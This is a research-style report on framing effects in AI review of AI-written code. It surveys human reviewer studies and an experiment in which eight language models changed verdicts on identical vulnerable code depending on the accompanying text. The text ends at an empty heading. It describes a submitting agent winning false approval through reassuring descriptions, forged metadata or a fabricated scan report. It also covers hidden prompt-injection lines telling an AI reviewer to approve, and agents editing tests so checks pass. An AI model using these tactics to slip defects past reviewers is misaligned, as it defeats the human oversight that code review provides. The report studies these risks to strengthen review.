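# Framing effects in AI review of AI-written code

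## What does an AI code reviewer see, and what is framing?

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it goes into use. For decades the reviewer was a colleague, but since 2025 it has often been a language model, and quite often the author is a language model too. A framing effect here is a shift in the reviewer's decision caused by what accompanies the code (the description, the author's name, a report that the tests passed) while the code itself stays the same. The practical worry is that if one AI agent writes both a change and its description, and a second AI agent decides whether to approve it, persuasive text might win approval for code that doesn't deserve it.

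### From coding agent to merge

Software teams keep their code in a repository, which stores the files and their edit history. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. It normally works on a separate copy of the code and saves its edits in steps called commits, each with a short commit message. It then opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change with a title and a description, submitted for review. The submitter is the person or agent who proposes the change and writes its description.

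What the reviewer has to judge is the diff, the lines of code that the change adds and removes. Here is a small one. An export function writes a list of records to a file, one record at a time:

```
 def export(records, out):
-    for i in range(len(records)):
+    for i in range(len(records) - 1):
         out.write(format_row(records[i]))
```

The minus sign at the left edge marks the old line, and the plus sign marks its replacement. The old loop goes through every record in the list, but the new one stops one record early, so the last record never reaches the file. The program doesn't crash, but an export of 1,000 customers contains only 999.

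Suppose one submitter describes this diff as "Change loop bound in export". Another submits exactly the same diff but writes that it fixes an off-by-one error and that all tests pass. An off-by-one error is a common programming mistake in which a loop runs one time too many or too few. We can call these the plain description and the reassuring description. The reassuring description seems to fit the diff at a glance, since a real fix for an off-by-one error would also add or remove a "1" at the edge of a loop. The claim about the tests may well be true, because if no test counts the rows in the exported file, every test passes despite the bug.

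Reviewers can also see test results from continuous integration (CI), which most projects use. A CI server builds the program, runs the tests on each proposed change and posts the results itself. A submitter can write "all tests pass" in the description whether or not it is true. The CI result is harder to fake, although an agent with permission to edit the tests can still do so by changing them.

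An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or with tools, that comments on a change or recommends approving or rejecting it. Anthropic's March 2026 product announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, describes one example. Several agents search the change for bugs in parallel, check the candidates for false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. The system then posts one overview comment and notes on particular lines. Reviews took about 20 minutes on average. The coding agent often responds to the review too. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that on the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an agent commonly fixes what a reviewer found before the human author returns.

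At that launch, Anthropic reserved approval for humans, but this has changed quickly. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the process as of October. Claude runs the tests before the pull request opens, and a second agent reads the diff in a fresh context. Once the request is open, the change can't be merged into the main version if a CI run fails or if the AI code review or a separate security review has an unresolved finding. A classifier then sorts the change by risk into one of three tiers, which require approval from two people, one person or nobody. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

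Other companies can now buy a version of this. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the documentation for a feature in public beta, Claude can post an approving review where a project's policy allows it, and that review can count as the one approval required by the project's rules on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Anthropic also lists ways a change can get through unread. For example, a rule may let Claude approve changes but not itself start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has examined. Anthropic's teaching material describes a different set-up, in which AI findings neither approve nor block a change and a designated owner of the code still has to sign off.

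The AI reviewer's verdict may be a comment, a block or a vote that counts toward the merge decision. In each case, the risk is a false approval, that is, approving a change that contains a defect the review should have caught. In the export function example, a false approval would mean merging code that leaves out the last record.

### How much code takes this route

AI writes most of the code at the AI laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Wang puts the share at about 90% for Claude Code's own codebase. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes at Anthropic before they merge. The turn to machine review is partly due to volume. Anthropic's main repository took in about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September,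 far more than people can read line by line.

A company that sells both the coding agent and the reviewer is hardly typical, though, and AI review is patchier in public code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched GitHub events from January 2024 to April 2026 for signatures left by AI products. They found 2.83 million pull requests by coding agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. In most of those cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. These counts are lower bounds because the search misses reviewers that leave no signature. The number of agent pull requests with an AI review grew from under a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third.

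Popular projects use AI reviewers more. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, AI alone reviewed 59%, people alone 10%, and both 31%.

### Why the reviewer gets a description at all

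Code alone doesn't show what its author meant it to do, so withholding the accompanying text to stop it from swaying a reviewer would also hide the author's intent.

If the export function's list always ended with a summary row, a total of the rows above it that customers should never receive, the new loop would fix a bug in the old one, even though the diff would be the same character for character. A reviewer with access to the whole repository might discover the summary row by reading the code that builds the list, but intentions are often found only in a conversation or ticket outside the repository, and a reviewer with only the diff would have to guess. Some reliance on descriptions is therefore rational. From here on, this report assumes that the list has no summary row, so every record is real and losing the last one is a defect, whatever the change is titled.

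### Framing and three of its forms

Framing, in the broad sense used here, is anything presented with the code that can change the reviewer's verdict while the code stays the same. It covers titles, descriptions, commit messages, names, reported checks and the instructions given to the reviewer.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code*, by Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), is the closest study of this subject. They tested how language models detect vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit), using three kinds of context that such tools ordinarily receive: who wrote the code, how the task is worded, and what an earlier analysis concluded. Each corresponds to a bias that psychologists had already found in people.

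In code review, the halo effect means judging code by its author's reputation. In the psychologist Edward Thorndike's classic demonstration of the effect, army officers rated physically attractive soldiers as more intelligent and dependable than others. In the code version, a model receives the same snippet twice, attributed once to a principal security engineer and once to a newly hired junior developer.

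Task framing is the wording of the reviewer's own instructions. Shahriar and colleagues, who call it simply "framing", contrast a request to verify that code "meets security standards" with a request to "identify security threats". Both ask for the same inspection, but the first suggests a routine check and the second a search for problems. Shahriar and colleagues cite a precedent from health advice, in which women who read about the negative consequences of not examining their breasts were far more likely to take up self-examination than women who read the equivalent message in positive terms. The distinction between task framing and framing in the broad sense matters when a coding agent might try to persuade the reviewer, because the operator of the review tool writes the reviewer's instructions and the submitter normally can't change them. A model that reacts strongly to task framing is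 sensitive to wording, but that alone doesn't give the submitter a way to influence the review.

Anchoring means keeping one's judgment too close to a value or verdict seen beforehand. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, with an experiment in which people saw a random number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 65 estimated 45%, and those who saw 10 estimated 25%. For a code reviewer, the anchor might be an earlier scan report that labelled the code safe. The reassuring description of the export change is similar, because it supplies a conclusion (bug fixed, tests fine) before the reviewer has looked at the loop. Unlike the random number, though, a scan report carries some relevant information, so a reviewer that moves towards it isn't obviously making a mistake.

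Biases found in psychology laboratories don't appear everywhere people make judgments. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) had 108 researchers review a fake scientific paper. One group first saw a results chart that seemed to be frozen by a technical fault and made the paper's method look almost useless. They gave lower scores than a control group that saw the working chart from the start. They then saw the working chart and could revise their scores, which became statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. A sample of 108 could miss a small effect, and the anchor was the reviewers' own earlier opinion, not somebody else's. Still, the result is a reason to measure framing effects in code review directly instead of inferring them from Thorndike's study of soldiers.

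### The test

Most research on automated detection treats the reviewer as a function from code to a verdict. Shahriar and colleagues argue that the function really takes two inputs:

f(C, S) → 0 or 1

S is the code, C is the context supplied with it, and the output is 1 if the reviewer flags the code and 0 if the reviewer passes it. A test for framing holds S fixed and varies C. In the running example, S is the diff with the shortened loop. A reviewer that flags this diff under the plain description but passes it under the reassuring one has changed its verdict on identical code, and the second verdict is a false approval.

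A single flip proves little, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. Shahriar and colleagues therefore define susceptibility over a whole collection of snippets. Write C⁺ for a reassuring context and C⁻ for an alarming one. A model is susceptible if

Pr[f(C⁺, S) = 1] − Pr[f(C⁻, S) = 1] ≠ 0

or in words, if the share of code it flags depends on which context came along. This measure has a blind spot. If reassuring text makes a model pass ten snippets that it would otherwise have flagged, and flag ten others that it would otherwise have passed, the difference is zero although twenty verdicts moved.

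It also doesn't show which verdicts were right. For that, researchers need recall, the share of defective code that the reviewer flags, and the false positive rate, the share of sound code that it flags. In an invented example, a reviewer checks 100 defective changes and 100 sound ones. With plain descriptions, it flags 80 of the defective changes and 20 of the sound ones, so its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 20%. With reassuring descriptions, those rates fall to 60% and 10%, so it misses twice as many defects and raises half as many false alarms. A natural reading is that the reassuring text raised the reviewer's decision threshold, which is how strong the signs of a defect must be before it flags a change.

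A changed verdict counts against the reviewer only when the change in context has no bearing on whether the code is right. If the description truthfully mentions a summary row, for example, the verdict on the export change should differ from the verdict without that mention, even though only the context has changed. To rule out such cases, experimenters usually use code with a known flaw that no description could excuse.

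### Explanations, false statements and hidden commands

Three other things can sit in a description, and only some of them are framing.

A useful explanation tells the reviewer something about the code's purpose that it can use and may be able to check. An example is "The last row is a total, so stop before it." If this is true, the code is right to stop there, and if it is false, the reviewer may discover that by reading the code that builds the list.

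The broad definition of framing includes false statements of fact, because they accompany the code and may change the verdict. Unlike mere presentation, though, a false statement can be checked against the code. In the running example, the claim to have fixed an off-by-one error is false because the change creates one, and a reviewer can discover this by checking the loop. "Small cleanup from the maintainer of the export module" might be entirely true, so a fact-check would not catch it, yet it could make a reviewer less careful. "All tests pass" poses the same problem when the tests do pass but none of them covers the last record.

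Prompt injection is the insertion of commands to the model into material that it should only be reading. A submitter might hide a line in the description, invisible on the web page, that tells any AI reviewer to approve. The attack works if the model obeys the text as an instruction. Framing contains no commands. It might be a sentence about an off-by-one error, which the model treats as information about the code and gives too much weight. Shahriar and colleagues make much the same distinction, and they note that filters and guardrails can often detect explicit malicious instructions, while the context they study looks like the ordinary contents of a pull request.

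Attackers can also use framing. To show the danger, Shahriar and colleagues forged commit metadata and fabricated a report from an earlier scan. These are lies but contain no commands, so the experiment is relevant to framing in a way that a successful prompt injection would not be.

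## Are human code reviewers swayed by how a change is presented?

Some kinds of context clearly change what human reviewers think of code or which flaws they find, while others have no effect that researchers could detect. The results depend a good deal on what was measured, since a reviewer may rate a function as easy to read because of a label next to it and still find the bug inside.

Reviewers look at the context of a change as well as its code. In 2019, Ford and colleagues tracked programmers' eyes as they evaluated pull requests on GitHub, then compared the recordings with what the programmers said they had looked at. According to *Beyond the Code Itself* (2021), a summary on the software-engineering research website It Will Never Work in Theory, the code came first, and technical signals such as the contributor's previous work came second. The programmers also looked at social signals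 more than they remembered. Looking at a contributor's record doesn't prove that it changed the reviewer's decision, but if reviewers misremember where they looked, their own accounts of whether they were biased are weak evidence.

### Comments and votes from earlier reviewers

On most projects, reviewers can read each other's comments before forming an opinion. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders*, tested whether this distracts them. They expected availability bias, the tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. A reviewer who had just read about one kind of bug would then find more of that kind and overlook other kinds.

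Spadini and colleagues had 85 participants each review one of two Java changes online. Most were working programmers, and 73% had at least three years of professional experience. Each change contained three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. A random half of the participants saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. The others saw no comments. The researchers then counted how many people in each group found the two bugs that the comment didn't mention.

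In the first change, the comment was about a null-pointer bug, in which a Java program crashes because a method receives an empty value without checking for it. Reviewers seldom look for these bugs because they expect the calling code to have checked already. In the second change, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input that makes the code return a wrong result.

| Bug left to find | Found with the comment | Found without it |
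|---|---|---|
| First change: second null-pointer bug | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| First change: wrong-result bug | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Second change: second corner-case bug | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Second change: null-pointer bug | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

Only the first row shows a significant difference. The odds of finding that bug (the number who found it divided by the number who missed it) were 12 times higher with the comment, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 68. Spadini and colleagues conclude that a comment about a neglected type of bug is a useful reminder and doesn't draw attention away from other bugs. The participants did show availability bias in a separate test. After the researchers flashed words containing the letter T on the screen and asked which letters occur in more English words, about 70% of the developers overestimated how many words contain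 T, as expected.

The reminder effect is convincing, but the evidence that the comment doesn't distract reviewers is weaker. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger sample would have shown at most a trivial effect. Yet in the first change, 82% of reviewers found the wrong-result bug without the comment and 67% found it with the comment. The interval for the odds ratio, 0.09 to 2.0, is compatible with both serious distraction and a modest benefit.

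Reviewers who missed the wrong-result bug often said they had assumed that the tests covered the corner cases. The experiment didn't vary the tests, so we don't know whether this assumption caused the misses. But "all tests pass" would encourage the same assumption in our export example.

An earlier approval is more worrying context than a comment that correctly points at a bug because, like the reassuring description, it suggests that there is nothing to find. In *Review Dynamics and Their Impact on Software Quality*, Thongtanunam and Hassan (2021) modelled whether reviewers voted for 83,750 proposed changes to two large open-source projects, OpenStack and Qt, using eight measures of what a reviewer could see about the author and earlier feedback. Reviewers were more likely to vote in favour when a larger share of earlier votes was positive, when there were fewer earlier comments, and when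 they had often reviewed the same author before. Votes were more strongly associated with this visible information than with characteristics of the change, such as the number of added lines.

Reviewers might agree with earlier votes because they copy them or because a sound change wins everyone's approval independently, and the study can't separate these explanations because it is observational. Some copying does happen, and the study quotes an OpenStack reviewer who gave an earlier reviewer's vote as a reason for approving. The share of reviewers who voted in line with earlier ones was associated with how defect-prone a change was, but less strongly than the characteristics of the change and the overall amount of reviewing were. The study concludes that teams shouldn't be too concerned about the effect on software quality. I would limit that conclusion to ordinary colleagues, since a submitter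 who deliberately collected easy early approvals might do more harm.

### Scores and hints

The clearest anchoring effects come from two experiments on how hard code is to understand. The first, *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues, 2021), gave 43 students three Java methods from open-source projects. Next to each method, the screen showed an invented "understandability" score from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). One group always saw a 4 and the other an 8, for the same code. The students worked out what each method would return for five inputs, and what it should return according to its documentation, and then rated how hard the method was to understand.

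The three ratings added up to an average of 15.4 out of 30 in the group that saw a 4 and 20.8 in the group that saw an 8, a large effect (1.29 standard deviations). This 5.4-point difference is nearly half the 12-point total difference between the displayed scores. The students who saw a 4 thought the code was harder, but they did no measurably worse on questions about what it does, on a measure that combined speed with correctness.

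The students had some reason to trust the score. During the introduction, the instructor showed them an easy example with a score of 1 and a much harder one with a score of 9, which made the metric look reliable, and told anyone who asked that experts had developed it. It is sensible to give some weight to a score that seems to come from experts when judging something as vague as understandability. The experiment also had no group without a score, so it can't show whether the 4 lowered ratings, the 8 raised them, or both.

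The second experiment added a control group and made the anchor less prominent. Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022), in *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, recruited 206 students and 50 professionals and put the anchor in the text that introduced the task. One version gave an expert system's difficulty rating of 3 out of 10 for the code, another gave a rating of 8 out of 10, and a third gave no rating. Each participant then judged one method, either easy or hard.

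The hint shifted ratings again, but by less. Its standardised effect was 0.165, while the real difficulty of the code had an effect of 0.418, about two and a half times as large. On the hard method, the students' average rating was 4.7 after the low hint, 5.3 with no hint and 6.2 after the high hint. On the easy method, however, students who had read the high hint gave a lower average rating (3.3) than students with no hint (4.0). Wyrich and colleagues report that the hint affected students and professionals alike, but their 50 professionals were spread over six combinations of hint and method, one of which had only two people. The study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

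Both experiments measured ratings, not missed defects. Nobody approved or rejected a change, and the instructions in the second said that the code was free of bugs. The first was closer to review because the students had to notice where a method departed from its documentation, and the false score did not visibly hurt their performance on that task. A title like "small, simple cleanup" may therefore make a diff seem simpler without hiding the bug in it. The title could still do harm if reviewers spend less time on code that seems simple, but that would be hard to see here because the students had to answer fixed questions, which left them little room to skim.

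The randomised peer-review trial described earlier found no significant anchoring. The group that first saw the broken chart rated the quality of the paper's evidence at an average of 1.91 out of 4, which rose to 2.39 after they saw the working one. The control group gave 2.35. On the overall score, the first group rose from 5.5 to 5.9 out of 10, against 6.0 in the control group. The trial supports a full correction more strongly for the first score than for the second. Liu and colleagues express each difference as the chance that a random control score is higher than a random score from the other group. For the overall score, this chance was 59% before the first group saw the working chart. Afterwards the plausible range was 40% to 61%, so the trial can't rule out that the original gap remained in full.

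Another difference is that these reviewers learned that their first impression rested on a technical fault, while the students never learned that the score was made up. People may drop an anchor when they have a clear reason to. A code reviewer who reads a false claim in a description usually gets no such correction, unless the code itself shows that the claim is false. Experiments on how scientific reviewers respond to each other have also produced conflicting results. Liu and colleagues cite one in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from invented colleagues, and a large trial at a machine-learning conference that found no evidence of herding in discussions.

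### Telling reviewers what to look for

The largest effect on the defects reviewers found came from changing their instructions, which is task framing as defined earlier. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 participants, most of them software engineers, review a 160-line Java change that let users register for a web service. The code had two security flaws: it wrote sensitive account data to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

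The researchers told all participants that the code compiled and passed its tests. They asked one group only to review it. They told a second group that they were interested in security issues and gave it a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups got the same instruction plus a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 questions, and the other's had seven tailored to this change. Both checklists included questions that pointed towards the two flaws.

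| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the data leak | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review task | 33 | 1 | 7 |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 | 25 |
| Instruction and long checklist | 35 | 16 | 20 |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 | 28 |

Braz and colleagues summarise this as an eightfold increase in the probability of detection, but the figure is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the change if read as a probability. Counting both flaws together, reviewers with only the security instruction found 44 out of a possible 82 (54%), and those without it found 8 out of 66 (12%). The instructed reviewers therefore found flaws between four and five times as often, which is still a very large effect for a couple of sentences. Adding a checklist produced no statistically significant further improvement, even when the checklist was tailored.

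Participants' explanations suggest why the instruction helped. Some in the first group had concentrated on structure and readability, while others assumed that somebody else would check security or that another part of the system dealt with it. The instruction could redirect reviewers' attention, but it couldn't supply missing knowledge. Most of the instructed reviewers who explained why they missed the MD5 flaw said they lacked knowledge or experience. One participant thought MD5 was a good algorithm, and a checklist question about weak algorithms doesn't help much with that kind of mistake.

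The experiment doesn't show whether the instructed reviewers became better at telling flawed code from sound code. Braz and colleagues don't report false alarms, and the experiment included no sound change for comparison, so the false positive rate is unknown. Recall went up, but part of the gain may come from a shift in the decision threshold, because reviewers who were readier to object to anything would also have found more of the planted flaws. Participants may also have guessed that researchers who ask about security have planted a security problem. A standing instruction at work, where most changes contain no such flaw, might have a weaker effect after a few weeks.

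The result matters here mainly as a warning about what ordinary review misses. Reviewers with no particular goal overlooked the data leak in 32 of 33 reviews, though the submitter did nothing to persuade them beyond saying that the tests passed. Every group was told this, so we can't tell from the experiment how much it contributed.

### Who wrote the change

Hiding the author's name could keep reviewers from judging code by its author's reputation. *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review* (Murphy-Hill, Dicker et al., 2021) describes a field experiment at Google in which 300 engineers carried out 5,217 reviews with the author's name hidden. A browser extension removed the name from Google's review tool and related emails. Another 95 engineers reviewed as usual, for comparison.

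The reviewers often knew whose code it was anyway. In ordinary reviews, they named the author correctly 77% of the time, said they were uncertain 21% of the time, and guessed wrong 2% of the time. The most common clues were the part of the code being changed and the nature of the change, followed by conversations with the author. Sometimes the description revealed the author, for instance by linking to a design document. Reviewers identified the author only 5% of the time in what Google calls readability reviews, where a certified reviewer from a company-wide queue checks that the code follows good practice in its language.

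Hiding authors' names did little measurable harm. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no significant difference in reviewing time between the two groups, although 36% of the reviewers thought at the end of the study that anonymity had slowed them down. Google did not have to undo anonymously reviewed changes significantly more often than changes that the same engineers had reviewed just before or after the experiment. When reviewers were asked about the main drawback, 111 of 233 answers mentioned lost context, such as the reason for the change, its urgency, or how well the author knew that part of the code. Another 48 mentioned that it was harder to talk to the author directly.

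The extension had a button that revealed the author's name, which reviewers pressed in about 1% of cases. Several of their reasons were good. For example, one reviewer was looking at a change that added a person to the list of people with control over some code, and the extension had blacked out who it was. An author's identity can therefore be part of what the reviewer has to judge, as a truthful description can.

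Murphy-Hill and colleagues say their experiment wasn't designed to find out whether anonymity reduced bias. It would have been a weak test anyway, because reviewers recognised three quarters of authors. One reviewer's comment does suggest a halo effect, admitting to being more willing to approve changes from a trusted person without fully understanding them. About a third of those who answered a question on benefits said they had reviewed more thoroughly because they couldn't rely on the author's expertise. A similar number noticed no benefit, and all of these responses are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour. For evidence from outside Google, Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a study of GitHub in which women's contributions were accepted less often when their profiles revealed their gender.

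Reviewers can also be swayed by being told that a machine wrote the code. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) tracked developers' eyes to study how they judge patches (small changes, usually bug fixes) labelled as human- or machine-written. They note that many developers are reluctant to accept machine-generated patches. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) found that the 37 students in their experiment were biased against patches labelled as machine-written. They controlled the quality of the code, used misleading labels to present it as the work of women, men or machines, and recorded the students' brain activity and eye movements during the review.

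So a label can lower people's opinion of code as well as raise it, and an agent would have had a better chance of winning these students' approval by passing for a person. But I don't expect the finding to hold for reviewers in 2026. The machines were automated program repair tools, which few programmers used at the time. Engineers whose colleagues now submit mostly AI-written code have far more experience on which to base their trust or distrust.

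### Interfaces designed against bias

Another way to protect reviewers, besides hiding information, is to change how the review tool presents the work. *Towards debiasing code review support* (Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues, 2024) describes prototypes that do this. They were meant to counter decision fatigue, in which judgment deteriorates after many decisions, and confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence so that it supports what one already believes. A reviewer of the export change would show confirmation bias by reading "fixes an off-by-one error", seeing a "- 1" in the diff, and looking no further.

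The researchers started from the premise that a reviewer under time pressure tries to validate the code instead of analysing it. Their first prototype therefore offered a comment form with three empty boxes for alternative solutions, to make the reviewer consider more than one. Test users filled in only one box, and some felt overwhelmed. The researchers replaced the form with a quick search for code examples, which users liked. They also added a button for asking an expert, but most users ignored it, partly because they didn't want to annoy a senior colleague. Another tool addressed the code author's confirmation bias by giving reviewers advice and a template for constructive comments, on the theory that harsh feedback makes authors defend their code instead of improving it.

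The most relevant prototype is a guided tour that leads the reviewer through the change before the review starts, using notes in which the author explains each edit. All the test users followed the tour to the end without skipping any of the change. The reviewers complained that they couldn't comment during the tour, but the researchers kept this restriction so that people would understand the whole change before criticising any of it.

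Jetzen and colleagues noted that the guide might bias the reviewer's comments. It lets the submitter choose the order in which the reviewer sees the code and the first explanation of every edit. In the export example, the submitter could add a stop at the shortened loop and explain that the old version ran once too often. The reviewer would then be certain to look at the faulty line, which is an advantage over skimming, but would already have the wrong idea about it.

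Nobody knows which effect would be stronger. Eight people took part in the evaluation, three in the early rounds and five in the last, and were asked whether the tools were pleasant and easy to use. The evaluation didn't measure bias or count missed defects. The authors suggest that the tools help to prevent bias, but their data can only show that reviewers would accept most of the tools.

### What carries over to AI reviewers

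The same experimental method can be used on language models, and in one respect it works better on them. A person who has noticed the shortened loop can't review the export change afresh under another description, so researchers have to compare different people, and groups of 17 or 33 leave wide margins of error. A model that keeps no memory between sessions can review the same diff hundreds of times under each description. Researchers can also add as many changes without defects as they like to count false alarms, which are missing from the human study of security instructions.

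The sizes of the human effects don't carry over to AI reviewers, because many of the causes are different. Lack of knowledge explained many of the missed MD5 flaws, but current models can identify MD5 as weak. Some reviewers left security to another team, which reflects how companies divide up work. A model doesn't get tired or worry about annoying a senior colleague. It may well respond to the wording of its instructions, but the human result doesn't show how strongly.

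Author identity is also easier to hide from an AI reviewer. Google's engineers could recognise each other's work from planning meetings and chats even when a browser extension hid the author's name, whereas an AI reviewer normally has only the text and tools that its operator provides. As with human reviewers, though, an AI reviewer that doesn't know who the author is might be unable to tell whether they had permission to make the change. A model also has less reason to be impressed by a name, because anybody can type "principal security engineer" into a prompt, while a colleague's trust may rest on years of the author's good work.

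None of these experiments made the most important comparison, which is to give human reviewers the same defective change with a plain description and with a reassuring one from the submitter. The studies of comments, scores, instructions and names test related effects, but they don't measure how often people wrongly approve a change after reading a persuasive description. If an AI reviewer approves the export change because of its description, we can't yet say whether a human reviewer would have done better.

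## Are AI reviewers swayed when the code stays the same?

At least the models that researchers were testing in early 2026 were swayed even when the code stayed the same. In the main experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, all eight language models changed some of their verdicts on identical code when the surrounding text changed. The largest and most consistent shifts came from the reviewer's own instructions, which a submitter normally doesn't write. Mentioning an impressive author or a reported check had less predictable effects on the three commercial models, and sometimes shifted their verdicts in the opposite direction from the one expected.

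### Thirteen ways to present the same code

The code came from two public collections of real security flaws. PrimeVul supplied 435 vulnerable C and C++ snippets, each paired with a harmless counterpart. CleanVul supplied 970 vulnerable Python snippets and 1,242 vulnerable Java snippets, with no harmless code for comparison. Five of the models have downloadable weights: Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder Next and Mistral Small 3. The commercial models were GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors.

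In the neutral condition, the prompt asked only whether the code was safe or vulnerable. The other conditions made this request reassuring or alarming by adding a sentence or rewording it. Shahriar and colleagues wrote two versions of each kind of context so that no result would depend on a single phrase. Including the neutral prompt, the model saw each snippet in thirteen different ways.

| What changed | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
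|---|---|---|
| Author, security reputation | Principal security engineer, formerly of Google's Project Zero | Newly hired junior developer |
| Author, other reputation | Long-time contributor with thousands of merged patches | First-time contributor with a rejected, inefficient patch elsewhere |
| Instructions, consequences | Recognising safe code prevents needless delays | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a security breach |
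| Instructions, task | Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify potential violations of those guidelines |
| Earlier result, explicit | An automated analysis marked the code SAFE | An automated analysis marked it VULNERABLE |
| Earlier result, implicit | The code passed the pre-merge security checks | The code did not pass them |

Shahriar and colleagues chose Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown vulnerabilities, because they wanted the most prestigious name possible.

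Their main measure is the recall gap, which is recall under the alarming version minus recall under the reassuring version. GPT 5.2, for example, caught 69.1% of the flawed C and C++ snippets after the sentence about delays and 90.5% after the sentence about a breach, a gap of 21.5 points. A positive gap is expected, because alarming text should make a reviewer object more often. A negative gap means the model caught more flaws after the reassuring text.

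### Which contexts moved verdicts most

Shahriar and colleagues report average effects of 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for the halo effect. They divided the size of each gap by the model's recall under the neutral prompt, then averaged over models, languages and versions, so these figures aren't percentage points. If a reviewer catches 60% of flaws under the neutral prompt, a gap of 20 percentage points counts as 33%.

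Dividing the gap by the detection rate under the neutral prompt makes weak detectors look more easily swayed. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 had nearly the same gap for the two sentences about consequences, 35.0 and 36.3 points. But Llama 3.3 caught only 52% of the flaws under the neutral prompt and Llama 4 caught 91%, so their relative gaps are 67% and 40%. The framing average also combines a change to the consequences stated in the instructions with a change to the task itself.

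The table shows the six comparisons for the C and C++ code separately and in points, which makes them clearer. The second column gives the average size of the gap across all eight models, ignoring its direction. An asterisk marks a gap that could easily be due to chance.

| What changed | All eight models | GPT 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author, security reputation | 12.6 | −4.4 | −0.7* | +3.8 |
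| Author, other reputation | 15.3 | +1.1* | −0.4* | 0.0* |
| Instructions, consequences | 25.2 | +21.5 | +13.6 | +19.9 |
| Instructions, task | 19.6 | +11.5 | +16.9 | +5.6 |
| Earlier result, explicit | 19.3 | −9.3 | +28.1 | +4.3 |
| Earlier result, implicit | 12.0 | −0.5* | +10.1 | +7.8 |

The instructions still had the largest effect, though by a smaller margin than the headline figures suggest. A plain SAFE or VULNERABLE label moved verdicts about as far as changing the task did. But the instructions had a more consistent effect. Every model responded to both versions in the expected direction and in all three programming languages, which isn't true of framings based on authors or earlier results.

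Nearly all of the gap for consequences came from the sentence mentioning delays and false alarms, which cut recall by an average of 25 points compared with the neutral prompt. Mentioning a security breach left average recall about the same. Shahriar and colleagues suggest this may be because a security reviewer already considers breaches, whereas avoiding delays is a new incentive to pass code. An operator might well mention false alarms because developers complain about them, but the reviewer would then miss more flaws.

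Changing the task produced the opposite pattern. Models scored only 3.5 points lower than neutral when asked to verify compliance, but 16 points higher when asked to find violations. As Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge, these two requests aren't equivalent, so it would be unfair to call the whole difference a bias. The result resembles the one for human reviewers in the previous section, who found far more security flaws when told to look for them.

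Context also mattered more for some flaws than for others. Two members of the team sorted the 14 most common types into those that a reader can spot from a familiar pattern, such as releasing the same memory twice, and those that require following the program's state, such as a division that fails only when an earlier value happens to be zero. Author descriptions produced an average gap of 17.0 points on the second group and 8.6 on the first, and earlier results produced gaps of 16.8 and 10.5. A model's verdicts are probably less certain on flaws it has to reason out, so a little context is enough to change them. Our shortened loop probably belongs with these harder cases, since `len(records) - 1` is correct in many programs. The sentence about delays was the exception, suppressing both groups almost equally.

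### The commercial models and their reversals

GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reacted in opposite ways to an explicit earlier verdict. Claude caught 61% of the flaws when the prompt said that an automated analysis had marked the code SAFE, and 89% when it said VULNERABLE. GPT caught 90% with the SAFE label, the same as with no label, but only 81% with the VULNERABLE label, even though that label was correct for every flawed snippet. The reversal was about as large in Java and Python. Shahriar and colleagues interpret it as suspicion of a blunt accusation, but they say they can't explain what causes such reversals. Mistral Small 3 went against the explicit label but followed the implicit one.

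Author descriptions had little effect on how many flaws the commercial models caught in C and C++ code. GPT caught slightly more when the author was described as a senior security engineer than as a junior developer, and Gemini caught slightly fewer. Claude's gap was close to zero on this code, but with the senior author it caught 9.7 points more in Java and 5.5 points more in Python.

Claude caught 73% of the C and C++ flaws under the neutral prompt, 83% when the prompt named a security engineer as the author, and 82% when it named a junior developer. Naming either author made Claude object more often to both flawed and harmless code. The recall gap doesn't show this effect because it compares the two authors only with each other. Without the neutral condition, the author line would have seemed to have no effect on Claude.

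### What a submitter could use

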